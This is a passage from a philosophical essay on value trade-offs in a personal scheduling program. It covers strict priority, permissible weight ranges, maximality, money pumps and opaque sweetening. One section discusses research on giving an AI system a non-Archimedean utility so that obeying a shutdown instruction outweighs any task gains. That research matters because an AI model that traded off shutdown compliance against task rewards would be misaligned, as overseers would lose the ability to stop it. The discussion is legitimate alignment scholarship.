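Strict priority, also called *lexicographic* ordering, violates continuity. Suppose care comes first, and a schedule X scores 9 for care and 10 for both work and health. Ines then ranks X above A, and A above C. Any mixture of X and C that gives C some chance has an expected care score below 9, so it is worse than A. X for certain is better than A, so no mixture of X and C is exactly as good as A.

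We can imitate strict priority with a large weight. If scores are whole numbers, a weight of 21 on care is enough, because two options' combined scores for work and health can never differ by more than 20 points. If the program scores care in tenths of a point, the weight must be above 200, and with arbitrarily fine scores no finite weight is enough.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, face the same difficulty in designing an AI system that always obeys an instruction to shut down. A designer could make the bonus for obeying larger than anything the system could gain from finishing one task, but gains from several tasks add up, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus a good result can't be compared with infinity plus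 a poor one.

One proposal represents utility as a list of numbers. The system compares options by the first number, which represents obedience, and uses the second, which represents the task, only to break ties. Such a utility is *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no quantity of gains at the lower level adds up to a gain at the higher one.

The obvious objection to strict priority is that a trivial gain on the first priority outweighs any loss on the lower ones, as when the schedule with 9.1 for care and 0 for everything else beat A. In practice, work and health may not count at all, because finely measured schedules hardly ever tie on care. Risk makes the objection more serious. Benavoli and colleagues note that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" strictly above its errands might never be allowed to drive to fetch a coffee.

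Ines could treat small differences in care as ties, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose work decides between schedules whose care scores differ by less than one point, and three schedules score (6.0, 1), (5.4, 2) and (4.8, 3) for care and work. The second beats the first on work, and the third beats the second on work, but the first beats the third on care.

Alternatively, she could require a minimum level of care and then add up work and health. With a minimum of 4, C wins with a total of 13. With a minimum of 6, C drops out and B wins with 12. With a minimum of 7, only A is left. This avoids both the cycle and the undue weight on trivial gains, but the choice depends entirely on a cut-off she may not have.

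Benavoli and colleagues answer that strict priority suits the shutdown instruction because it is relatively clear and designers can plan for its consequences. They think vaguer moral rules are harder to treat this way, though not impossible. The same seems right for Ines. She could sensibly put "never miss his hospital appointment" above everything else, because a schedule either keeps that commitment or breaks it. Care scored from 0 to 10 is much less suited to strict priority.

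### Methods borrowed from moral uncertainty

Philosophers face a similar problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. She may think a theory about welfare is 60% likely and a theory about rights 40% likely, but the two theories score her options on different scales. One proposal is to rescale each theory's scores to have the same variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average) and then weight each theory by its probability.

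If we treat Ines's priorities as equally weighted theories and equalise their variances over her four schedules, A totals 8.1, B 8.2, C 8.9 and D 7.4, so C wins. Her health scores vary least, so the method enlarges them most, and a point of health counts for about 1.5 points of care. If the schedules hardly differed in their effects on her health, swing weighting would give health little weight, while equal variance would magnify the differences until health counted as much as anything else. The equal-variance ranking also depends on dominated options, since removing D would put A above B.

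One could instead measure the variance over all the weeks Ines might ever face. But, as *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out, equal variance gives enormous influence to anyone who wants exactly one outcome and considers all the others equally bad. The paper argues that this is dangerous when combining the wishes of billions of people but not when one person combines moral theories, partly because she considers far fewer options. A scheduling program, however, might consider thousands. Suppose only one of 10,000 possible weeks would save Ines's main contract, which is all that matters for her work, and half would provide adequate care. After rescaling to equal variance, the difference between success and failure is about 100 for work and 2 for care.

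Another proposal is Nick Bostrom's *moral parliament*, in which imaginary delegates represent the moral theories, and more probable theories get more influence. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a version in which the delegates negotiate as if chance will decide the vote, so even a small group of delegates has some bargaining power.

Suppose each of Ines's priorities has one delegate. If the delegates fail to agree, each has a one-in-three chance of imposing its favourite schedule, which gives expected scores of about 6.3 for care, 5.7 for work and 5 for health. Schedule A scores lower than this for work, B for care and health, and C for care, so the three delegates would not all accept any one schedule in place of the lottery. They might do better by trading concessions across weeks, but for a single week the parliament chooses at random.

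More basically, both methods fit Ines badly because she is certain that all three of her priorities matter. A theory's probability gives it a natural weight, but that doesn't help to weight priorities she is sure of. Giving equal influence to theories that seem equally likely may be fair, but there is no similar reason to treat her priorities equally, and she may care less about her own health than about her father. The methods would make more sense if, as an epistemicist would say, she had exact weights but didn't know what they were. Eckersley concludes that simple exchange rates, parliaments and softmin all contain a version of the exchange-rate problem.

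### Where the weights come from

When Ines gives work's swing a weight of 80, she may be reporting something that was already true of her. Her answers would then be measurements, and she could check them against each other. Weights of 100 for care and 80 for work imply that one point of care is worth about 1.5 points of work, so she could ask herself whether she accepts that trade. Consistent answers to many differently worded questions would be good evidence that she had a weight to discover.

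There are reasons to doubt that she would. Benavoli and colleagues think people are generally unable to apply the same weight in every comparison, and they model the weight as varying from one forced choice to the next. Care may also have no unit until Ines decides how to trade it off against other things. In an online comment, Nebel quotes John Broome's similar view about groups, that amounts of people's good get their meaning in such a way that they add up to the general good. Nebel prefers to think comparisons of these amounts have an independent basis.

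Ines's answer might instead be a decision to adopt 80 as a policy, much as she adopted a policy of ignoring her craving for poker. Before that, there might have been no fact about whether A or B was better for her. Afterwards, a program that returns B follows her values as she has settled them, and if she had said 70, it would have been right to return A. Changing the number next month wouldn't show that this month's schedule was misaligned, whereas correcting a bad measurement would.

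Often, though, the designer sets the weights. Wang describes how self-driving cars choose a path by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang calls this "pragmatic, not normative", since nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgment. Wolny (2025) compares subjective, objective and hybrid ways of setting weights. "Objective" in this literature usually means that the weights come from the scores rather than from anyone's judgment, so a company could use such a method without consulting Ines. The same is true of equal weights if they are only the program's default setting. If the company sets the weight on work at 80, Ines gets schedule B, as she would if she had chosen the number herself, but the company has decided between her father and her job.

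## A set of acceptable choices in place of a single best one

Ines may be unable to say whether the swing in her work deserves a weight of 80 or 70, but she might be able to give a range. Suppose she is sure that her father's care should carry 0.3 to 0.5 of the total weight, with work and health sharing the rest equally. All the weights that meet these conditions are her *permissible weights*, meaning that they are consistent with her values but her values don't single one out. Her schedules then have these totals.

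| Weight on care | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.15 | 6 | 5.75 | 4.75 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 6 | 5.25 | 4.25 |

If *w* is the weight on care, A totals 3.5 + 5.5*w*, C totals 6.5 − 2.5*w*, and B totals 6 whatever *w* is. A overtakes B when *w* rises above about 0.455. Throughout the range, C totals at most 5.75, so it stays below B, and D comes last.

The *acceptable set* contains the options on a menu that Ines's values do not rule out. Here it is {A, B}, and a rule is aligned with her on this menu if it returns either one. The undominated set also contains C, but at every permissible weight, B's advantages for her father and her work outweigh C's advantage in health. Without B, the acceptable set would be {A, C}, because C beats A at weights below 0.375.

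A range of weights also produces the pattern that the small-improvement test detects. If A's health score rises from 5 to 5.2, the improved schedule beats A at every weight. But it beats B only at weights above about 0.444, so it and B are still unranked. A would beat B throughout the range only if its health score exceeded about 7.4.

### Best options and maximal ones

In his account of maximisation, Amartya Sen distinguishes between optimal and maximal options. An option is *optimal*, or best, if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better. When two options are unranked, neither is at least as good as the other, so a menu can have maximal options without a best one. Ines's menu has no best schedule, but A and B are both maximal. Sen (2017), in *Reason and Justice*, says that writers on ethics often overlook the distinction and treat reasoning as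 unfinished until it reaches an optimal conclusion.

People may have to choose whether or not they have completed their judgment, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. In the usual story the donkey is indifferent between them, but Sen prefers a version in which it cannot rank them. Both haystacks are better than starving and neither is ranked below the other, so both are maximal, and Sen concludes that it would be foolish to wait for a best option. Ines also needs a schedule by Monday whether or not she has ranked A against B, and a week with no schedule is presumably worse than either.

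Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, replies that a donkey that understood what it would lose by waiting would rank the haystacks as equals. That doesn't follow, because both haystacks can be better than starving without being equally good. If they were equal, an extra mouthful of hay on the left would make the left one better, but it might not do so.

An option can be good enough without being maximal. The philosopher Michael Slote argues that choosing a good-enough option can be rational even when a better one is available. C might be a good enough week for Ines, but it is not maximal, because B is better at every permissible weight.

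Every finite menu has a maximal option as long as no options form a circle in which each is better than the next. If some do, as under majority rule among Ines's priorities, there may be no maximal option. Jitendranath suggests treating all the options in such a circle as equally good and picking any of them, and sees no counterintuitive results from doing so.

On Ines's menu, D also belongs to the majority circle, because C beats D and D beats A, so the program could return D even though C dominates it. One of the principles in Jitendranath's defence also makes D acceptable. It holds that if *x* is acceptable on a menu, and *y* is acceptable when the choice is only between *x* and *y*, then *y* is acceptable once we add it to the menu. Under this proposal, A is acceptable among A, B and C, and D beats A, so D is acceptable once we add it.

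Permissible weights avoid the problem because they never produce circular preferences. Each weight gives an ordinary ranking, and if every ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, every ranking also puts X above Z.

### Representing gaps with several utility functions

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that expected utility theory can do without the completeness axiom. A person whose preferences have gaps can still have a utility function that gives a higher number to whichever of two options she prefers. But the function also gives numbers to options she hasn't ranked against each other, so a higher number doesn't always mean that she prefers the option.

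In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found a representation that works in both directions, using a set of functions instead of one. Suppose a person's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy versions of the independence and continuity axioms. Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that she finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y exactly when

E[*u*(X)] ≥ E[*u*(Y)] for every *u* in *U*,

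where E is the expected value. If the functions disagree about two options, she has not ranked them.

For Ines, each weight from 0.3 to 0.5 gives one function in the set. Her overall ranking contains only the comparisons that all these functions share: B is above C, C is above D, and A is above D. A is unranked against B and C because the functions do not all order those pairs the same way. In Endriss and Grandi's terms, her permissible rankings form an oligarchy. These rankings share more comparisons than her three priorities did, because each ranking already trades the priorities against each other.

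A program that always sets the weight at 0.4 has a function of Aumann's kind. It ranks B above A, which Ines hasn't done, but it never contradicts a ranking that holds under all her permissible weights.

### Best at some weight, or beaten at none

"Not ruled out" can mean two things when the permissible functions disagree. Under the philosopher Isaac Levi's test of *V-admissibility*, as Jitendranath explains it, an option passes if it is best according to at least one permissible function, and mixtures of permissible functions are also permissible. Sen's test of maximality, applied to a set of functions, is easier to pass because it excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it according to all of them.

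The two tests give the same result for Ines's four schedules, but they can differ. For example, three weeks might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for care and work, where care's weight can be anything from 0 to 1 and work gets the rest. No weighting ranks the third week first, so it fails Levi's test. It passes the easier test because neither of the other weeks beats its total of 4 at every weight. The first week totals less than 4 when care's weight is under 0.4, and the second does when care's weight is over 0.6.

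Such cases can arise without extreme scores. Suppose Ines's menu gains a schedule E, which scores 8.7 for care, 2.4 for work and 5 for health, for a total of 3.7 + 5*w*. E beats A at weights below 0.4 and beats B at weights above 0.46, so no single schedule beats it throughout her range. But at every weight in that range, A or B beats it.

If the program returned E, Ines could fairly ask why, since under every permissible way of weighing her priorities, some other schedule on the menu was better. The only defence would be that no particular schedule was clearly the one to return instead. That defence is weak, and Levi's test seems better if the permissible functions capture everything she cares about.

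With (4, 4) it is less clear that they do. Adding the square roots of the scores put that week first, and Ines may well accept that formula. So when an option that attracts Ines fails Levi's test, the list of permissible functions may be too short. Likewise, if she may also judge a week by its worst score, C is the best schedule on her menu and belongs in the acceptable set after all.

### Wang's blockage problem

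Optimisers fail to tell unranked options from equal ones, which Wang calls the *identification problem*. In his example, a shopper can have either three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, whether she is indifferent between them or cannot compare them.

Wang also considers whether a model's probabilities could indicate a hard choice by being spread evenly over the options, but an even split could equally come from a tie or from the model's ignorance. Large language models can describe a choice as hard when asked, but in Wang's view they are then predicting human responses rather than comparing the options in light of the objectives.

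Many alignment methods need one set of weights, but no set is correct if the person's values don't fix exact weights. Wang calls this the *blockage problem*. He imagines ethicists who agree about every value and are certain that several formulas for combining those values are permissible. They have nothing left to disagree about or find out, but an agent that uses one formula will give a definite answer where they all see a hard choice. Pure utilitarianism and a strict order of principles avoid the problem, but Wang thinks most value systems that people might want to give an AI do not.

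This is an obstacle to finding the correct weights, but less of one to making aligned choices if alignment requires only an acceptable choice. A program that fixes the weight at 0.4 picks a schedule from every menu that is best at a permissible weight, so its choices are always acceptable. It would be wrong, though, if it told Ines that B is better than A, and it cannot identify which weeks are hard enough to hand back to her. Wang says that people have long let ordinary software choose for them without requiring it to recognise hard choices, but he thinks the problem is more serious for AI agents because their tasks are broader and people supervise them less directly.

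### Several reward models that must agree

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models (functions that score its options), each with slightly different weights. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options as equal, the agent is indifferent between them. If the models' rankings conflict, the choice is hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible rankings to jurors in her head.

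The proposal resembles robust optimisation, an engineering technique for choosing well when the right weights are uncertain, but Wang distinguishes the two. Robust optimisation assumes that one set of weights is correct and allows for a continuous range of possibilities, whereas Wang's models have separate, exact weights, none of which is the correct one. He presents the proposal as a conceptual exploration and doesn't test whether it would work in practice.

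The choice of models for the jury matters. Wang's smallest example has two. Suppose Ines's range ran from 0.1 to 0.5 and the agent had one model at each end. The model at 0.1 ranks C first, with 6.25 against B's 6, and the model at 0.5 ranks A first. Because they conflict, the agent correctly reports a hard choice. But neither model ranks B first, even though B is best at every weight from 0.2 to about 0.455. An agent that chose only between its models' top-ranked schedules would exclude the one that is best at most of Ines's permissible weights. Levi's condition on mixtures prevents this, because mixing the two models produces all the weights in between.

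Someone also has to know which weights are permissible before building the jury. If engineers trained several models on Ines's past choices, the models would disagree partly because the data were sparse or noisy. An observer couldn't tell this from disagreement between permissible rankings. Wang finds the same confusion in other methods. The usual data wouldn't help to separate the two, because people who compare a language model's answers for training have to pick one and, as Benavoli and colleagues point out, cannot report that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues instead describe a chooser by a function that takes a menu and returns a set of options, like the acceptable set.

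Requiring unanimity also makes trivial conflicts look like serious ones. A and E never differ by more than 0.05 points at any permissible weight, but the models would rank them differently, just as they do A and B. An agent that stopped for every such conflict would be tiresome. To avoid this, the agent would need to record how large each conflict is as well as whether one exists.

### Whether a set gives enough guidance

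An acceptable set may be too large to help, because dominance alone rules out very few options when a person has many priorities. If a thousand schedules had independent random scores, on average about 29 would be undominated with three priorities and about 270 with six. Permissible weights shrink the set further, as they did when they removed C from Ines's set, but how much depends on how narrow her range of weights is.

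Spizzirri argues that even when only a few undominated options remain, the system must still make the hard choice of which one to act on. It can apply a hidden weighting, which brings back the common measure that plural values were supposed to lack. It can choose arbitrarily, but in his view it can then no longer be called aligned. Or it can ask a person each time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

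Spizzirri's second point assumes that alignment requires a unique answer. If Ines's values permit A and B but not C, and nothing in them decides between A and B, a program can choose between those two at random without ignoring her values. Choosing at random among all three would ignore them, because the program might pick C. The claim that the program is aligned is then more modest than Spizzirri wants, but it can still be false, so it is worth checking.

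Jitendranath makes a more fundamental objection, that being maximal doesn't justify a choice at all. In *Sophie's Choice*, saving one child seems no better than saving the other, so both options are maximal and, on Sen's view, justified. Jitendranath counts a choice as hard only if no option is justified, so Sen's view implies that Sophie doesn't face a hard choice, which seems absurd.

But some philosophers think Sophie's options are equally bad. If so, both are optimal, and Jitendranath accepts that a menu with an optimal option is not hard. The absurd result that her choice is not hard then follows without relying on Sen. Her choice is terrible probably because of what she loses whichever child she saves, and she would lose it even if both options were permissible.

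There is also a formal version of the objection. Jitendranath proposes that adding an option to a menu cannot make it hard if two things are true: the menu was not hard before, and the newcomer does not make a hard choice with any option one could justifiably have picked. Combined with Sen's view, this rules out hard choices altogether:

1. A menu with one option has a maximal option, so it is not hard.
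2. In any pair, at least one option is no worse than the other, so no pair is hard.
3. Adding options one at a time therefore never produces a hard menu, however long it gets.

Jitendranath starts from the premise that hard choices exist, and so rejects Sen's view. A defender of acceptable sets can grant the proof and say that hard choices exist in another sense, as choices where a person's values permit several options and she cares a great deal which she gets. The dispute is then over whether any menu leaves a person with nothing she may justifiably do. If some menus do, and Ines's is one of them, then neither A nor B is an aligned output and the program can only return the choice to her. Jitendranath does not examine Levi's test, and since A and B also pass that test, a program could use it instead.

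### Where the range ends

Ines gave a range because she had no exact weight, but the range has two exact ends. If its upper end were 0.45 instead of 0.5, A would never be best and would drop out of the acceptable set. The set is just as sensitive to the equal split between work and health. With care at 0.3, moving 0.04 of the weight from work to health (0.31 and 0.39 instead of 0.35 each) gives C 5.79 and B 5.76, which makes C acceptable. Ines's values probably don't distinguish 0.45 from 0.46, or an equal split from a nearly equal one, so the indeterminacy seems only to have moved from the weight to the edge of the range.

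The problem has moved, but it now matters less. If Ines is confident that 0.4 is a permissible weight, B is acceptable wherever the range ends, because B is best at 0.4. D is always unacceptable because C dominates it. Only the status of A and C depends on where the range ends, and the program can choose well without settling that by returning B. The same method works on any menu, because some option is always best at a clearly permissible weight.

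An auditor can show that a choice was acceptable by finding one clearly permissible weight at which it was best. Showing that a choice was unacceptable requires knowing where the range of permissible weights ends, and there may be no fact about that. Under a standard of this kind, auditors will therefore tend to find it easier to clear a program than to fault it.

The method requires at least one clearly permissible weight. Someone who agrees with Joseph Raz that companionship involves refusing to put a price on it might say that no exchange rate between visits to her father and paid hours is permissible. Her set of acceptable choices would then have to come from dominance and whatever particular comparisons she is willing to make, and it would probably be larger.

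### Always breaking the tie the same way

Suppose the company that sells the program earns more when its customers work longer hours. It writes the rule so that the program returns the schedule with more paid work whenever two schedules are unranked. If the menu is the same every week, the program returns B every week. Each output is in the acceptable set, but the program has put work ahead of her father in every close case. Spizzirri's hidden weighting describes this well, because on this menu the rule gives the same result as one built for a customer whose weight on care is 0.3.

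A random choice removes the company's influence over which option is picked, but it needs probabilities, and equal probabilities are not neutral. If the program also lists a version of A with the same scores and one visit moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, a draw with equal chances picks one of the two A schedules two times out of three. This is the column-splitting problem applied to options instead of priorities.

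Judging a long run of weeks as a single choice doesn't reveal the bias under Ines's weights. Always taking B gives her an average total of 6. Alternating between A and B averages about 5.6 if care's weight is 0.3 and about 6.1 if it is 0.5, so these two plans are also unranked. If Ines objects to getting B every week, as she might well do, her reason isn't in the table. She may want neither her father nor her work always to come second, in which case her priorities should include a fair turn for each over time. Or she may be content with the weeks themselves but object that the company picked the tie-break. Sen allows for this too, since he holds that preferences can depend on how a choice is made and who makes it. Letting Ines set the tie-break herself would meet that objection, even if the program still returned B every week.

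## Sequences of choices and choices under risk

No matter who sets the tie-break, a program can return an acceptable schedule every time and still serve Ines badly over several choices. Suppose next week's calendar holds A′, a version of schedule A with a lunchtime walk that raises its health score from 5 to 5.2. On Thursday a client's request makes B possible, and the program replaces A′ with B. On Friday A becomes available again, but without the walk, and the program replaces B with A, which leaves Ines with her original schedule minus the walk.

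| Schedule | Father's care | Paid work | Health | Beats B when care's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 9 | 2 | 5.2 | above 0.444 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 | – |
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | above 0.455 |

Ines's permissible weights on care run from 0.3 to 0.5, so the program can acceptably replace A′ with B, and then B with A. But A′ dominates A, so the two replacements together lose 0.2 points of health and gain nothing.

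### The money pump

Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor who has circular preferences among three contracts. The professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract. Ines's preferences are not circular, but A and B are hard enough to compare that she could still lose a small improvement by swapping between them.

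The argument that something has gone wrong here needs three premises. One is that the program knows on Thursday what will happen on Friday, because an agent who loses out through ignorance need not be irrational. Another is that the program ignores the past and considers only the options it can still reach, a principle Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. On Friday, A′ is no longer available, so the program compares only A and B.

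The last premise is that the program will swap whenever the new schedule is no worse. Ines's values allow this but don't require it. A program that moved only to better schedules would have kept A′ throughout. People may behave like this too. Lederman (2023) notes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with what they have. The drawback is that the first schedule entered in the calendar tends to stay there.

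Gustafsson calls this kind of pump "non-forcing" because the program could have refused either swap. He thinks it would be a poor way to exploit someone, since the exploiter might end up having only traded B for A′. But Ines can lose her walk without an exploiter, through ordinary changes to a calendar. Gustafsson holds that the likelihood of such a sequence is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to meet. Likelihood does matter to whether a particular program is aligned with Ines, and calendars change often.

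The reason Ines cannot rank A and B also matters. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) compares the two standard readings of the lawyer-or-clarinettist example, which treat it as a gap in preferences or as indeterminacy. No single weight supports both of the program's swaps. Below 0.444 only the second swap is a loss, above 0.455 only the first is, and between those weights both are. If Ines has one ranking that is vague or hidden, at least one swap was a mistake, although nobody may be able to say which. If her preferences have a real gap, neither swap was a mistake by itself, and only the pair is objectionable.

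### Looking ahead

Gustafsson argues that the first swap is the mistake. Someone who ends up with A should regret giving up A′ rather than B, since B was no better than A. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So if Thursday's swap is irrational when Friday's follows it, it is also irrational when the program would have kept B.

This gives a rule of precaution that forbids any move that could lead to something worse than staying put but not to anything better. Thursday's swap could lead to A, which is worse than A′, or to B, which is not better than A′. A cautious program therefore keeps A′, and the simple pump fails.

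But caution makes a different pump possible, one that compels the agent's choices. Suppose the program holds A′ and knows that it will receive offers until it accepts one or has rejected four, in this order.

| Offer | Schedule on offer in exchange for A′ |
|---|---|
| 1 | A with a health score of 5.1 |
| 2 | A with a health score of 5.0 |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B with a health score of 2.9 |

Every version of A in this series is unranked against both versions of B. We can work backwards from the last offer:

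1. At offer 4, the program may keep A′ or take the worse version of B, since neither beats the other.
2. At offer 3, declining could therefore lead to the worse B and could not lead to anything better than B. Precaution requires the program to take B.
3. At offer 2, the real choice is between A with 5.0 and B, so the program may take either.
4. At offer 1, declining could lead to A with 5.0, which is worse than A with 5.1, and could not lead to anything better. Precaution requires the program to accept.

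The program gives up 0.1 points of health, although it could have kept A′ by declining all four offers. Gustafsson concludes that having any gaps in one's preferences is irrational.

One objection is that declining all four offers would not go against any of Ines's preferences. The program accepts the first offer only because of what it might do at later ones, but it makes those later choices itself. If it is certain to keep A′ at the end, it has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson considers an agent who is certain to follow a particular tie-breaking rule, and replies that his argument makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. He admits that the objection succeeds if following the tie-breaker is rationally required, but such a requirement would violate Decision-Tree Separability. The case for the pump therefore depends on whether past options may affect present choices.

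### Remembering what was passed up

*there are no coherence theorems* stresses that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions as well as logic. It holds that the argument against gaps depends on a crucial assumption that is likely false, namely that the agent won't follow a policy such as "never choose an option that is worse than one I have already turned down".

With this policy, the program can swap A′ for B on Thursday. On Friday it must refuse A, because A is worse than A′, but it could still accept a version of A with a health score of 5.3. So the policy doesn't make B the better schedule, and much of the gap between A and B remains. In the series of four offers, the program can decline everything and keep A′.

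Gustafsson discusses six ways an agent might be resolute, meaning that it sticks to a plan it would not otherwise follow. The mildest is to follow a plan as long as one doesn't prefer to depart from it. If rationality required this, his pump would be blocked, but he sees no reason why rationality should require it. By Friday the loss of A′ is a sunk cost, and nothing about A′ makes B a better schedule than A. He also thinks it irrational to object to being pumped in itself, which rules out the reply that Ines has a further preference against it.

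An agent might also escape a money pump by revising her preferences after adopting a plan. Gustafsson replies that if she has to do this, the argument has succeeded, since it suggests her original preferences were defective. Alternatively, she might make herself unable to depart from the plan. Gustafsson objects that people who adopt plans can usually still abandon them, and that a real way to bind herself would be an extra option at the start of the decision problem, possibly with a cost.

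These objections are good when the agent is a person deciding on Friday what to do, but weaker against a decision rule. A designer can write a program that can't swap B for A after giving up A′, and the program only has to keep a list of rejected schedules to do this. The program can also use a complete ranking without Ines revising hers, so its need for one doesn't show that the gaps in hers are a defect.

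Gustafsson relies on the principle that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences were already at fault. He argues that we never choose a whole sequence at one moment, so a requirement that applied only to whole sequences could not guide us. But someone who writes a decision rule chooses its output for every menu at once, so such a requirement can guide her even if no single output is at fault.

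### Two acceptable weeks and a dominated fortnight

Remembering rejected schedules protects Ines when the program revises a single week's schedule. It doesn't help across weeks, because last week's B is no longer available. If the program compared each week's schedules with those rejected the week before, one unusually good week could rule out every schedule for the next.

Suppose Ines must twice choose among three undominated weeks, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for care and work. A program that only avoids dominated options may choose (4, 4) for her both times. If scores add across weeks, that gives her (8, 8). Choosing (10, 0) and then (0, 10) would give her (10, 10), which is better for both her father and her work.

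Whether this is a failure depends on how the weeks add up for Ines. If a week with no care leaves her father without meals, a perfect week afterwards may not make up for it. If we add the square roots of the scores instead of the scores themselves, the moderate plan dominates, with 4 on each priority against about 3.2. The program has to use the sum that describes her concerns, and scores for single weeks aren't enough to determine which one does.

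Levi's stricter test, that an option must be best at some permissible weight, can also allow dominated plans if the program applies it with different weights in different weeks. Let B′ be schedule B with its health score raised from 3 to 3.2. Suppose the program chooses between A and B′ in the first week, and between A′ and B in the second.

| Plan | Father's care | Paid work | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
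| A, then B | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| B′, then A′ | 15 | 11 | 8.4 |

A beats B′ when care's weight is above about 0.464, and B beats A′ when it is below about 0.444. Each choice in the first plan is therefore acceptable on its own menu, yet the second plan dominates the first. The program gave up more of its other values for each unit of care it gained in one week than it got back for each unit of care it gave up in the next.

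A program that keeps to one permissible weight cannot make this mistake, provided that the weekly scores add. If it chooses the schedule with the highest total at a weight of 0.4 every week, no other plan can have a higher total at that weight, as a plan that dominated its choices would. Unlike comparing whole plans in advance, this works even if next week's menu is unknown. The same program would take B on Thursday and would not swap it for A on Friday.

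However, Ines need not want the same trade-off every week. If she wants to alternate between favoring her father and favoring her work, she may prefer A one week and B the next. Even a fixed weight permits this if it is 5/11 (about 0.455), because A and B tie at that weight. Using one fixed weight is a simple way to avoid dominated plans, but not the only way.

So a rule can make an acceptable choice from every menu and still be misaligned over time. We can fix this by applying the standard to policies, counting a policy as acceptable only if no other policy available to the program would do better by everything Ines cares about. This rules out some combinations of individually acceptable choices, but it still leaves more than one acceptable policy.

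### Hare's sugar

Suppose a coin toss replaces the two weeks, and the program must commit Ines to one of two arrangements before the toss decides which schedule she gets.

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B′ | A′ |

The sweetened arrangement adds 0.2 points of health to whichever schedule she gets. But if the coin lands heads, she gets B′ rather than A, and if it lands tails, she gets A′ rather than B. Neither schedule is better in either case. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, starts from preferences like these, which fail the small-improvement test, and notes that the attitude may feel like "tortured ambivalence". Philosophers call the choice between the two arrangements *opaque sweetening*, because the person can't see which sweetened prize she will receive.

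Hare favours taking the sweetened arrangement. One reason is *stochastic dominance*, which Francis and Gustafsson illustrate with money in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but the first gives even chances of $4 and $2 rather than $3 and $1, so anyone who likes money should take it. It shouldn't matter which side of a fair coin a prize is attached to. Similarly, both arrangements give Ines an even chance of some version of A and an even chance of some version of B, but the sweetened versions are better, so she should take the sweetened arrangement.

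We can also reason one priority at a time. Both arrangements give her father an even chance of 9 or 6, and her work an even chance of 2 or 9. They differ only in health, which averages 4.2 with the sweetening and 4 without. Francis and Gustafsson make this point about someone who can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a poet, and is offered an extra dollar of salary whichever career a coin toss selects. Considerations of fulfilment balance out, so the extra money favours the sweetened gamble.

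### The case for leaving it

The opposing principle is that Ines need not prefer a gamble if, however the coin lands, she won't prefer the gamble's prize. One argument for this is that if Ines knew how the coin had landed, she would not prefer the sweetened prize, and it seems permissible for her to defer to her better-informed self.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't adopt every attitude we expect to have later. Suppose one gamble pays A′ on heads and A on tails, and another pays A on heads and A′ on tails. Ines should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though she certainly won't be once she knows the result. Similarly, someone offered a bet on heads and a bet on tails knows that they would prefer one of the bets to not betting if they knew the result, but it may still be wise not to bet. If deference fails in these cases, its defenders need to explain why it works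 when the expected attitude is a lack of preference.

A second argument is that gambles matter only as means to outcomes, so a preference between gambles must rest on a preference between outcomes. One way to apply this is to ignore every state in which neither outcome is preferred and decide by the rest. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to circular preferences. Suppose A′ is preferred to A, and three gambles yield (A′, B, A), (A, A′, B) and (B, A, A′) in three equally likely states. The first gamble beats the second in the first state, the second beats the third in the second state, and the third beats the first in the third state. All the other comparisons are between B and either A or A′, where neither outcome is preferred, so they are ignored.

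This example refutes only that version of the thought. Someone can still permit Ines to be unmoved by the sweetening without telling her to ignore unranked states. Francis and Gustafsson therefore offer a direct argument for taking the sweetening. Their argument uses a week of flu that scores 0 on everything, and three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
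| 1 | A | B | Flu |
| 2 | Flu | B | A |
| 3 | B | Flu | A |
| 4 | B | A | Flu |

Each gamble is the previous one with the flu week and either A or B swapped. Flu is worse in every respect than either schedule, so these are ordinary comparisons, and it doesn't seem to matter which equally likely state brings the flu. By the *sure-thing principle*, states in which two gambles have the same outcome can't affect which is better. Ines should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so between the first and the last. Those two differ only in that A and B have changed places, so she shouldn't care which side of the coin brings A and which brings B. Reversing the prizes in the plain arrangement leaves her no worse off, and adding the sweetening then improves both prizes.

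Francis and Gustafsson answer the objection that the argument assumes nearly everything it sets out to prove. They reply that they apply reasoning about chances only where every outcome is comparable, and that rejecting it there would mean giving it up almost entirely. Their reply seems right, and the argument is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle.

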